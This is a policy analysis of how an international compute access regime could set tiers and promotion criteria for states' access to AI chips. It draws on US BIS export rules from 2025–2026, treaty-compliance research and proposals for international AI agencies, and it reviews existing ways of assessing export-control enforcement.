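# Designing promotion criteria for states in an international compute access regime

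## How states have been given or refused access to AI chips

A compute access regime is a set of rules, made by one or more states, that determines how much compute each state may obtain and on what conditions. Compute means the processing power of AI chips, whether owned or rented. The regime sorts states into tiers, and states in the same tier have the same access and duties. Most existing practice fits into three tiers. In the lowest, case-by-case access, officials decide each application separately. In the middle tier, capped access, a country may import chips up to a fixed total. In the highest, open access, most buyers need no individual permission. A promotion criterion is a condition that a state must show it meets before it moves up a tier.

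The United States has the most extensive regime of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers it and has revised it several times since 2022. The regime offers fewer models for promotion criteria than one might expect.

### Licenses, re-exports and foreign-made chips

Training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of specialized chips running together for months. Few companies can design such chips, and fewer still can manufacture them. The chips are also physical goods that have to be shipped across borders and housed in buildings with large power supplies. A trained model is much harder to control, because its weights, the numbers that training produces, are a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), generally known as the AI Diffusion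 Rule, rested largely on this difference. BIS reasoned that a country without thousands of advanced chips could not train such weights itself, but that a single leaked copy of another country's weights would be very hard to recover.

The basic instrument is the export license, a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a stated use. A license exception lets a seller ship controlled goods without applying, as long as the sale meets standing conditions. For other sales, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces in advance how it will review applications. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse it, while under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant makes a strong enough case for approval.

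US export controls continue to apply after the first delivery. Sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another, such as a server from Singapore to Vietnam, is called a re-export. If the server stays in Singapore but passes to a new user or a new use, that is an in-country transfer under US law. Either can require US permission, as the original sale did.

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export rules still cover a sufficiently powerful chip made abroad if the chip, or the main equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of listed US technology or software. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS extended this coverage from certain groups of countries to the whole world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the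 worldwide coverage when it discarded most of the rule in November 2026. The US government can therefore decide who may resell a Taiwanese-made chip in Dubai, though whether a particular sale needs a license depends on the destination, the buyer and the use.

BIS compares chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same because multiplying by bit length is meant to offset such differences. The strictest controls begin at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with high enough performance for their area.

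### The AI Diffusion Rule

Until 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly decided whom to refuse. In October 2022 it began to require licenses for advanced chips bound for China. A year later it extended the requirement to other countries on its lists of concern, which then included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to companies headquartered in countries under a US arms embargo, wherever they operated. Most states were not on these lists, and their companies could buy the chips without a license.

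BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule extended the license requirement for advanced chips to all destination countries, but relaxed it to very different degrees for three groups of states.

Eighteen foreign destinations received effectively open access: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could buy chips without a license once they certified that they would not pass them to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing time to train a frontier model. BIS kept its presumption of denial for China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. The remaining countries, well over a hundred, formed a middle group with capped access, which put Poland and India in the same position as Brazil and Singapore.

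For a middle-group country, BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed to that country totaled 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. After that it would refuse. The cap covered the three years from 2025 to 2027 as a whole. Because BIS set it in TPP, a chip with twice the power would use up twice as much of the cap, so a country could not import more computing power as chips improved. BIS meant the cap to allow enough computing power for any AI model short of the frontier.

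Several other allowances sat around the cap.

| Allowance for the middle group | TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Default national cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| National cap with the full increase for government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
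| One validated company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

(The company allowances are all exact multiples of 15,825, so the drafters seem to have counted in H100s and converted afterwards.)

A validated end user is a company that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled items without a separate license for each shipment. The company rows in the table describe the national version of this status, which covered one country at a time. BIS set those allowances about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster it thought a developer would need for the most advanced models. Several validated companies could operate in the same country, and their chips didn't count toward the national cap. So a country with a cap of 50,000 chips could in principle host several companies with 320,000 each.

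Companies from the top group, which included the United States, could also get a universal authorization. This single authorization let a company build data centers almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, as long as it put no more than 7 percent of its total computing power in any one country outside the top group and no more than 25 percent in all of them together. The national cap was therefore probably less important to a middle-group government than which companies BIS validated and where those companies chose to build, since these decisions would mainly determine how much compute ended up on its territory.

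### Two conditions and no test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two reasons for choosing the destinations in the top group. It wrote that in each one "the government has implemented measures to prevent diversion of advanced technologies". Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a place or user that the authorization did not cover. BIS also wrote that each destination had "an ecosystem that will enable and encourage firms to use advanced AI models" in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners.

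These two sentences are the closest the rule came to promotion criteria for open access. They gave governments outside the group very little to act on, because BIS did not specify which measures against diversion it had in mind or how well they had to work, and it left "ecosystem" undefined. Six pages later, BIS repeated both conditions in different words to justify a related exemption for model weights. In this second version, firms were to use AI in ways that "may have significant economic benefits", and BIS left out the common security interests. It also changed measures "to prevent" diversion to measures "with a view to preventing" it. A state that has passed a good law but enforces it badly arguably meets only the later wording.

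The meaning is also unclear from the list of eighteen. Ten EU members were on it, but Poland, Austria and Portugal were not, even though the same EU regulation governs exports of sensitive civilian technology from all of them. If diversion was the reason, the countries had to differ in how they enforce that regulation, but BIS published no findings on enforcement in any country. If the ecosystem was the reason, nobody outside the agency could tell what Poland lacked.

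Companies received far more guidance on how to qualify than states did. BIS set out nineteen numbered guidelines for validated data centers, some detailed enough to prescribe a fifteen-minute response time to intrusion alarms. It listed the information an application must contain, gave the postal address for it and, for the universal status, promised a decision on complete applications within 30 days where appropriate. States had no application form, no specified evidence to submit and no deadline for a reply.

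Governments could improve their position in one way without joining the top group. If a government assured the United States that it would protect advanced chips in line with US security interests, BIS could raise that country's cap by up to 100 percent. The country would not have gained open access, since BIS kept a separate list for countries that had given an assurance. BIS published no model text for an assurance and described a procedure only for companies. It said that a license applicant who wanted chips beyond a country's cap should say so in the application and include contact details for foreign officials the US government could talk to.

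That separate list, of countries with assurances, was empty when BIS published it and still empty six weeks later, in the February 25, 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025). Six weeks is very little time for governments to reach an agreement, so the empty list is weak evidence about whether any state was willing to give assurances. It does mean that there is no published example of an assurance that BIS accepted, and other governments could have learned a good deal from one.

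BIS may have had defensible reasons for being so vague. Evidence about smuggling often comes from intelligence that an agency cannot publish, and a state that passed a published test would have grounds to complain if Washington still refused it. The rule was also interim, open for comment until May 15, 2025, and BIS planned to review the caps each year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, so more detail might have followed. BIS may well have had private criteria too, but other governments could not have worked toward them without seeing them.

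### From three groups to a list of five

BIS never put any of this into practice. Most of the rule's duties were to begin on May 15, 2025. That month, after protests from industry and from US partners and allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it had not settled what the replacement would be. Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty afterward over which parts of the rule were still valid. It is therefore unknown whether a national cap of 50,000 chips would have held, or how reliable a government's assurances would have been.

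In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to the summary in the Federal Register (2026), the chip must already be on sale in the United States, and an independent US laboratory must test it. The exporter must certify that US supply is sufficient and that production for China will not take factory capacity away from US customers. The recipient must have shown adequate security procedures. None of these conditions depends on anything the Chinese government has done or might do, so although the rule improved China's access, it offers no criterion that another state could try to meet.

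In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the AI Diffusion Rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This formally rescinded the earlier rule, including its national caps and worldwide license requirement, which BIS said it had never enforced. BIS restored the earlier license requirements for its older groups of countries of concern and added a control on data centers abroad that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. It also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary may add any other country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

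All five countries and Poland were in the 2025 middle group. Poland has since moved, on paper, from capped to open access without having to demonstrate anything. Singapore now needs licenses, and the public record does not show what it did differently.

BIS gave diversion as its reason, but it described the five countries' risk as "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and as "unacceptable" a few paragraphs later. A country's risk could easily be higher than normal without being unacceptable. BIS gave no evidence for any of the five in the summary or the list of changes that follows it: no estimate of how many chips went missing, no smuggling cases, and no account of what the authorities in Bangkok or Brasília failed to do. It did not mention the five countries in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry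 and Security, 2026), where it explained the rule purely as a way to stop buyers from getting round existing controls by renting chips in third countries.

An exemption makes it even harder to tell what the list is based on. The license requirement does not apply to chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the shipments. In Johor, a Texan company's server and a Malaysian company's server are subject to the same customs service and export-control law. The exemption is odd if BIS worries mainly about that service and that law. But if BIS worries mainly about who owns the chips, it is unclear how a better customs service would improve Malaysia's access to them.

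The same passages don't describe how a country can get off the list. BIS can remove a country at any time by amending the regulation, and the five governments can file comments until January 19, 2027, like anyone else. But the summary provides only for additions, and Morrison Foerster's outline of the five-country requirement mentions the exemption for American companies but no procedure for leaving. BIS has also warned that states that tolerate evasion of the rule may face penalties, which gives governments a reason not to become more lax but no indication of what they would gain by becoming stricter.

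An Indonesian ministry that wanted the license requirement lifted would know that the US government considers Indonesia riskier than normal, but not what the normal level is, how BIS measured Indonesia against it, or what change would be enough. BIS has moved five states down at once, but it has not yet published what a state would have to show to move back up.

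## Deciding what a higher tier grants and what it must protect against

A designer who wants to give states clearer conditions than BIS did must first work out what could go wrong with the chips, and then which states earn a promotion and what it gives them.

### Four harms

More chips in a country create at least four risks. Smugglers may divert them. A barred company may rent them remotely. Thieves may copy the weights of a model that a foreign developer runs there. The promoted government may use the chips in ways the exporting states would have refused to support, such as preparing cyberattacks.

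| Harm | Where the chips are | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Gone from the declared site | Customs records, serial numbers, counts of chips in their racks |
| Remote use by a barred party | In place | Who the customers are, who owns them, which large jobs they run |
| Theft of model weights | In place | Security tests of the site, access logs, staff vetting |
| Misuse by the promoted state | In place | What public bodies run on the chips, and how the state behaves generally |

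Of these cases, only diversion involves missing chips. An inspector who accounts for every server in a data center has therefore learned a good deal about diversion but almost nothing about the others.

Even for diversion, the evidence has to be physical. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. The smugglers falsified the shipping papers to hide where the chips were going, so officials who accepted them as proof would have seen nothing wrong.

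According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), export controls depend on officials being able to verify end use after a sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop barred parties from getting equivalent compute through the cloud or by pooling weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. In a tiered regime, the government seeking promotion is responsible for part of this work.

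Engineers also treat the harms as separate problems. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists verifying chip location, verifying workloads and preventing model theft as distinct unsolved problems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) proposes a tamper-proof add-on for AI chips that could help with all three, using a different method for each. It would check a chip's distance from trusted landmarks, verify claims about how much compute went into a model, and encrypt weights before they leave the device. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security, so a regime designer should plan on human inspectors for some years.

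Misuse by the state is the hardest of the four to test for. A government can run an honest customs service, know every customer in its data centers and guard the buildings well, and still use the chips against its neighbors. Testing for misuse requires evidence about the state's intentions and future conduct, and the danger grows as the state grows. A designer who tests only for diversion, remote use and theft should admit that the regime relies on trust when it comes to misuse by the state.

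### A state, a company or a single site

The AI Diffusion Rule sorted states into tiers and also validated companies. A regime could go further and approve individual buildings. The right choice among these depends on who can be held responsible for each harm.

A government can be held responsible for its laws, for whether customs officers open crates and prosecutors bring cases, and for whether a data center needs a license and can lose it. It can't stop every guard from propping a door open or every customer from lying on a form and hiding behind shell companies, but it can require operators to prevent such things and punish those that don't. Criteria for states should therefore cover rules, inspections and penalties. If promotion required a record with no violations, the government would be held responsible for other people's honesty and would have a reason not to look for violations.

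Aviation divides the work in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether a country can oversee its airlines to international standards, and can ban those airlines from operating in the United States if it can't (Trager, Harack et al., 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI*). Governments also act on single sites. After a Russia-bound charter flight from Sharm el Sheikh crashed in 2015, Britain stopped all flights to and from that Egyptian airport.

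For compute, approving individual sites is suited to preventing the theft of weights, because two data centers in the same city can differ enormously in how well they protect a model. Approving companies is suited to controlling remote use, since the company holds the customer records. To guard against diversion, the state itself must be approved, because only the state has customs powers and courts. The same is true for misuse by the state, since even the best-run company has to obey the government where its servers are located.

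A regime can combine these units, but if approved companies can import as many chips as they like whatever the country's tier, its government has little reason to work for promotion. The AI Diffusion Rule had this weakness because validated companies' chips did not count toward the national cap. Closing the company route would penalize careful companies for the host government's failings. A reasonable compromise is to let approved companies import chips into lower-tier countries, but more slowly and in smaller quantities than the same companies could after the country's promotion.

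### What each tier gives

A tier can vary the number of chips, the speed of approval and the reporting duties. One workable ladder looks like this:

| Tier | Number of chips | Approval | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case access | Whatever officials allow in each order | A decision on every order | The buyer confirms delivery and installation of each order |
| Capped access | A fixed total in TPP for a set period | A decision within a deadline, such as 30 days; none needed for small orders | Operators regularly report their chips and largest customers |
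| Open access | No fixed total | No individual permission for most buyers | The same regular reports, plus prompt notice of missing chips and break-ins |

Each promotion removes a check. Under case-by-case access, a licensing officer in the exporting state reviews every buyer. Under open access, nobody there does, so the promoted state has to catch the suspicious buyers the officer would have caught. A larger chip allowance also increases the harm the state could do by misusing the chips itself. For each grant, a designer can identify the check it removes and write a criterion to replace it.

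When a state is promoted, it makes sense to relax permission requirements first and reporting requirements much later, because reducing reports sooner would cut off information just as the number of chips starts to climb. BIS's exemption for American companies in the five listed countries likewise drops the license requirement but still requires reports.

A reporting duty also has to be specific enough to enforce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes national rules by whether a reporting duty names an addressee, a trigger, a period and a consequence. "Operators shall cooperate with the authorities" names at most an addressee. A complete duty would require a data center operator that cannot account for a controlled chip to notify the export-control agency within 72 hours or risk losing its license.

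Companies could do much of the reporting instead of the promoted state. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that a basic registry of advanced chips could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A small ministry could then compare the registry with what it finds on its territory, which is much cheaper than building a registry from scratch.

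Gomes argues that restricting compute without offering a supervised alternative drives demand toward smugglers, offshore providers and other places where nobody can audit it. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the smuggling case shows that people evade controls but not that the controls reduced oversight overall. Still, a state in the lowest tier needs some lawful route to compute, if only because it cannot otherwise build a record of handling it well. Many states have little record so far. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions and that 30 of those offered GPUs, the type of chip on which most AI runs. If a country has no such chips, the absence of losses is not evidence that it could keep track of 50,000.

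### Five tests of a criterion

After making those choices, the designer can start proposing criteria and rejecting most of them. The designer can do much of this screening with five questions. The table applies them to two candidate criteria, one fairly good and one bad.

| Test | Published prosecutions for chip smuggling | "Shared values" |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders observe whether the state meets it? | Yes, from court records | They can observe speeches and votes, and will read them differently |
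| Does it lie within the government's power? | Mostly, although courts decide the outcome and there has to be a smuggler to catch | Unclear, because nobody has defined it |
| Is it costly to fake? | Yes, if the cases reach the organizers | No |
| Does it bear on a named harm? | Yes, diversion | Perhaps misuse by the state |
| Can a small state afford it? | It can afford a trial, but not a steady supply of them | Yes |

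The observation test comes first because the other tests are useless without it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) designs a system for halting dangerous training runs, and it separates setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance. It argues that verification has no benchmark without clear rules. "Shared values" fails the observation test because two honest assessors could study the same country for a year and disagree, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

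Prosecutions are a better criterion, but an imperfect one. A country with two data centers and no smugglers will have no cases to publish, and a quota would push it to prosecute clerks for paperwork violations. The designer can fix this by asking whether the state investigates every credible referral from abroad and publishes the outcome, a standard that small states and states without smuggling can also meet. However, this criterion still provides no evidence about the theft of model weights.

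A criterion that is hard to fake may also be hard for an honest state to meet. The best criteria are far harder for a dishonest government to meet than for an honest one. Admitting foreign inspectors at short notice is an example, since it is easy for a state whose chips are all in place and hard for one that has sold some of them.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) contains an example of checkable conditions, although it rates countries' AI governance, not chip quotas. To reach tier B on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), a country needs policy arrangements specific to agents. To reach tier A, it also needs requirements on permissions or oversight, and some regulatory action. The conditions on cross-border cooperation include a signed memorandum with another country and, separately, joint investigations or similar cooperation since 2024. Anyone can check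 either condition, but a memorandum is much easier to produce than a joint investigation, which requires staff, time and a foreign partner who would notice if it were a sham.

There is a serious defense of "shared values" as a criterion. Misuse by the state is a real harm, customs statistics don't measure that risk, and in practice governments will refuse to supply compute to a state they distrust, however good its inspectors are. If this defense is right, governments should keep that judgment separate from the criteria, as an openly political veto with a named decision-maker. A state would then know whether it had failed a test or been refused for reasons that inspection could not change.

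### Do conditions change states or only sort them?

If every state that meets the criteria goes on to behave well, the criteria may have improved those states' behavior, or they may only have selected states that would have behaved well anyway. Political scientists have debated this question about treaties, most thoroughly in an exchange about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. States that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary transactions such as imports.

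The promise appears to have a large effect in the raw data. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26 percent), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (76 percent) for countries that had not. Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences between the two groups in a 2000 study and still found that acceptance lowered the probability of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points.

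Von Stein suspected that much of this was selection. The Fund encourages countries to accept Article VIII once they have already removed most of their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions began falling about four years before they signed, from 70 to 31 percent. Von Stein then modeled countries' decisions to sign and their behavior together, allowing unmeasured factors, such as a government's commitment to open markets, to influence both. In that model, signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. On this view, Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because joining takes enough effort to deter governments that don't intend to comply.

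Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen which states join and constrain them afterwards. A government that has accepted the burdens of joining has staked its reputation, and will try harder than an uncommitted one to keep its word when circumstances change. They also argue that a treaty may lead to improvement before signing, since a government may reform because it wants to join.

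Their statistical objections are serious. One variable in von Stein's model, which marks the years after a country signed, predicts signing almost perfectly, so the model cannot produce reliable estimates. When Simmons and Hopkins ran the model without its correction for selection, the effect one year after the last restriction was 16.4 points, up from 12.9 with the correction. Selection therefore explained only a small part of the gap between the two studies. Most of it came from other modeling choices, especially how each study handled the passage of time.

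Simmons and Hopkins then paired countries that signed with similar countries that did not. Signing reduced the probability of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1. They found partners for only 42 to 47 of the 66 signers. In the first of their matched samples, restrictions had barely fallen before signing, from 70.5 to 65.9 percent, so the large estimate may describe countries that had yet to make most of their reforms. Pairing also cannot rule out a hidden difference in political will, although they matched on signs of it, such as membership in the world trade system.

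Neither side has shown that the other mechanism is absent, so a designer has to allow for both. If conditions mainly select states that would comply anyway, the regime has to rely mostly on its entry test. It should require several years of good conduct before promotion, be wary of a burst of good behavior in the last few months, and reassess the state when the government or industry behind its good record changes. It should also avoid treating every unpromoted state as a bad risk. Von Stein suspects the Fund was better at keeping unsuitable countries out than at persuading suitable ones to join.

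If conditions change states' behavior, the regime should publish them early, because a secret test gives states no reason to reform, even if it can still be used to select them. The regime should also offer intermediate rewards, help states that are trying to meet the conditions, and make continued access depend on continued performance.

The Fund did not directly reward countries for signing up to Article VIII or punish them for staying out, whereas promotion to a higher tier of chip access could be worth billions of dollars in data centers. That should strengthen the incentive to reform, and equally the incentive to pretend to reform. Designers can get some evidence of which is happening by recording how each state behaves before the criteria become public. If inspections begin only afterward, the criteria probably prompted them, though the inspections may still be for show.

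### Two proposals for an international regime

So far the US government has mostly set the conditions. Two proposals would give part of that job to an international body. They differ on what the body would examine and how directly its verdict would determine access to chips.

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions (states in their role as regulators) and leave them to supervise companies.

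1. The organization would develop standards with national regulators. In one version, each state must license the development of models above a computing threshold (they suggest 10²⁴ operations, to be adjusted over time), the companies that train large models, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centers would have to account for the chips they buy, protect models from theft, refuse unlicensed AI companies, and report customers who train frontier models.
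2. Each state would write the standards into its own law and enforce them.
3. The organization would assess whether the state had adopted the rules and could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues suggest judging results, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it rates countries on eleven outcomes in the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing.
4. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export chips to those states, and could make both restrictions a condition of certification.

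The last option would require a certified state to police access by others. Punishing a violator usually takes political will, but under this option punishment would be the default, and governments would need political will to avoid it. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch and could fall apart if an important market left.

Small states get more attention here than in most proposals. At a state's request, the organization would monitor companies directly, while the state kept the power to punish them. Such help has precedents. After an aviation audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also pairs standards with support for states that struggle to meet them, and notes that the international bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering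 monitor jurisdictions and in some cases check enforcement.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would set safeguards for frontier AI and monitor compliance, at first through documents and remote checks and later perhaps through inspections of the largest data centers. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state found not to comply. This agreement follows Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards.

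Belfield would build the agreement in phases. Chips would first get unique identifiers and a registry, then a documented chain of custody with random audits, then hardware features that could, for example, confirm their location. Participating states would withhold chips from countries outside the agency's system only after these phases. A refused state could come into compliance and ask for reassessment. A state could not avoid the pressure for long by stockpiling chips, because they go out of date quickly.

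| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | International AI Organization | International AI Agency, with participating states able to reassess |
| What it examines | The state's laws and its capacity to enforce them | National regulation, and also projects such as companies and computing clusters |
| Standard | Licensing of models, companies and data centers, in one version | Safeguards for frontier AI, plus tracking of advanced chips |
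| Trade that follows | Restrictions on AI imports from uncertified states, and optionally on chip exports to them | No large exports of advanced chips to states that fail |
| What a passing state gains | Eligibility for chips, with other conditions possible | Permission to buy large quantities |

The proposals overlap more than they appear to in the table, and Belfield describes the difference between examining jurisdictions and examining projects as a spectrum. Trager and colleagues have good reason to keep international staff out of the leading companies, where they might learn commercial or military secrets. But the organization must then rely on national regulators, including in countries where the regulator is the weak point. Belfield's agency could carry out its own inspections if states let it in.

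National laws also differ in form, which complicates any common standard. Some countries ban certain AI practices while others permit them subject to conditions. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, an agreement written for one approach does not transfer easily to the other. This is a reason to judge results, as Trager and colleagues suggest, rather than compare the wording of statutes.

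Belfield raises the objection that such an agreement would allow some states what it denies to others, as critics say the nuclear treaty does, and thinks large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. Belfield replies that export controls already divide states this way, and that an agreement would at least offer a path to fewer restrictions. This reply is convincing only if states can actually follow that path. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies without China, so some states might be shut out whatever they did.

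Of the four harms, both proposals best address unsafe AI development and model theft, and Belfield's registry also helps considerably against diversion. Neither does much about a government that misuses its own chips, and Trager and colleagues exclude military and intelligence systems from the start. Both proposals also allow only a pass or a fail, so a regime with three tiers would still have to decide what to grant for partial compliance.

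The proposals differ most on what a state gets for passing. Belfield would permit a compliant state to buy large quantities of chips. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for exports but probably not sufficient, because governments already base their chip restrictions on other factors as well. This forecast is more realistic, but it gives a finance minister less reason to pay for inspectors and a licensing office, since the United States could still refuse to allow the exports.

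## Testing export-control enforcement

To test a state on diversion, an assessor must find out whether the state can stop controlled chips from leaving its territory and whether it does so.

### Six parts of a working system

Suppose a trader in a capped-access country buys fifty AI servers for a local data center and then resells them to a company in China. To stop the sale, the country needs a law that forbids it and a control list that covers the servers. Licensing officers have to refuse a permit, or, if the trader never applies for one, customs officers have to find the shipment. If the servers leave the country anyway, investigators have to build a case, often with help from abroad.

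| Part of the system | Document or figure that would prove it | What doesn't prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power over exports, re-exports, transit and brokering | The statute, its penalties and the text of any order made under it | A press release |
| Control list | An entry that covers AI chips, and servers containing them, by performance | A general entry for "computers" |
| Licensing staff | Technical officers, applications, refusals and median days per decision | An organization chart |
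| Customs targeting | The share of relevant shipments inspected, and finds per hundred inspections | The number of scanners |
| Investigation and prosecution | A log of every referral and its outcome | The maximum sentence |
| Cooperation with foreign inspectors | Requests for end-use checks, the share granted and median days until entry | A signed memorandum |

(An end-use check is an inspection, after delivery, of whether goods are where they should be and used as declared.)

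The law has to cover foreign-made chips as well as domestic products. It also has to cover transit, when goods pass through the country on their way elsewhere, and brokering, when someone arranges a sale between two other countries without handling the goods. Free-trade zones are a common gap. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024), which ranks 200 countries and territories by their controls on sensitive trade, reports that 132 countries have joined the main convention on customs procedures. Only 27 of them have accepted its recommendation that customs officers be allowed to check goods in free zones at any time.

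Licensing figures are of little use unless the assessor also knows the licensing officers' workload. Four officers who decide 4,000 applications a year have less than two hours for each, which is hardly enough time to check who owns the buyer. An office that refuses no applications may have honest applicants, or it may approve them all without checking them properly. An assessor can find out which by reading a random sample of its files.

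Customs officers also face a technical problem, because Albright and colleagues consider the international product codes used to sort goods too broad for sensitive items. The code on a declaration may not distinguish an AI server from an ordinary one, so officers have to look at the weight, declared value and route too, and at whether the importer is known.

A weakness in one part of export-control enforcement can disable another. About two-thirds of all countries have an extradition treaty with the United States or the United Kingdom, but these treaties apply only when the conduct is a crime in both countries. If a country hasn't made it illegal to export AI chips without a permit, it probably can't extradite a trader for doing so.

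### What existing assessments measure

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires states to control trade that could help spread nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A UN committee keeps a matrix for each state. Each row covers a duty, such as controlling transit, and has cells for the relevant law and its enforcement. The matrix has no weights or total score. Albright and colleagues use it in their index, giving full credit for an X in a cell, partial credit for a question mark and none for a blank.

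The enforcement cell covers "civil/criminal penalties, and measures of implementation", so a state can get an X for a penalty that no court has ever imposed. Much of the information comes from the states themselves. The committee has confirmed enforcement mechanisms for transit in about 119 countries and for transshipment, the transfer of cargo from one vessel to another, in 88. About 17 fewer countries reported on transshipment than on transit, although many cited the same statute for both. A blank cell may therefore mean that a state has no such law or that it didn't finish the form. The matrices are useful in promotion decisions as an index of statutes, but they provide very little other evidence.

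The US State Department assesses countries to decide where to send trainers and equipment under its Export Control and Related Border Security program, which works on laws, licensing, enforcement and outreach to companies. The White House's *Export Control Assistance*, a 2004 program review, rated the program effective. Even so, a 2006 improvement plan required officials to review how they set priorities among countries and to use the results of an independent evaluation. They had not finished when the White House recorded their progress. State keeps its country ratings largely internal, so a government can't use them to learn what it lacks. Reusing the ratings for promotion would raise another problem, because governments have a reason to admit weaknesses when they want training but to hide them when they want chips, so the same questionnaire could get different answers.

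The Peddling Peril Index is the most open of the three. It scores countries out of 1,300 points on 104 indicators in five categories. The table gives the weights and the results for two states on BIS's November 2026 list, with Russia for comparison.

| Category | Weight | Maximum | Singapore | Malaysia | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International commitment | 7.7% | 100 | 70 | 43 | 78 |
| Legislation | 15.4% | 200 | 192 | 198 | 188 |
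| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 15.4% | 200 | 166 | 145 | 155 |
| Ability to prevent proliferation financing | 30.8% | 400 | 265 | 190 | 148 |
| Adequacy of enforcement | 30.8% | 400 | 348 | 305 | −105 |
| Total | 100% | 1,300 | 1,041 | 881 | 464 |

Albright and colleagues gave enforcement and financing the most weight because they wanted to measure implementation, but none of their enforcement indicators counts seizures, refused licenses or prosecutions for smuggling. Interpol membership, which 193 of the 200 countries and territories have, is worth about 19 of the 1,300 points after weighting. A control list that a project staff member could find online in roughly ten minutes is worth the same. The researchers could not find systematic data on whether companies can report their own export violations, so they substituted voluntary disclosure of unpaid tax, worth about 9 points.

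The index comes closest to measuring practice when it deducts points, for example for documented violations of sanctions on North Korea or for ignoring repeated illegal exports. These deductions explain how Russia can have nearly full marks for legislation and a negative score for enforcement. They are good at exposing flagrant cases, but a 20-point gap between two conscientious states could depend on whether one of them has a nuclear industry association.

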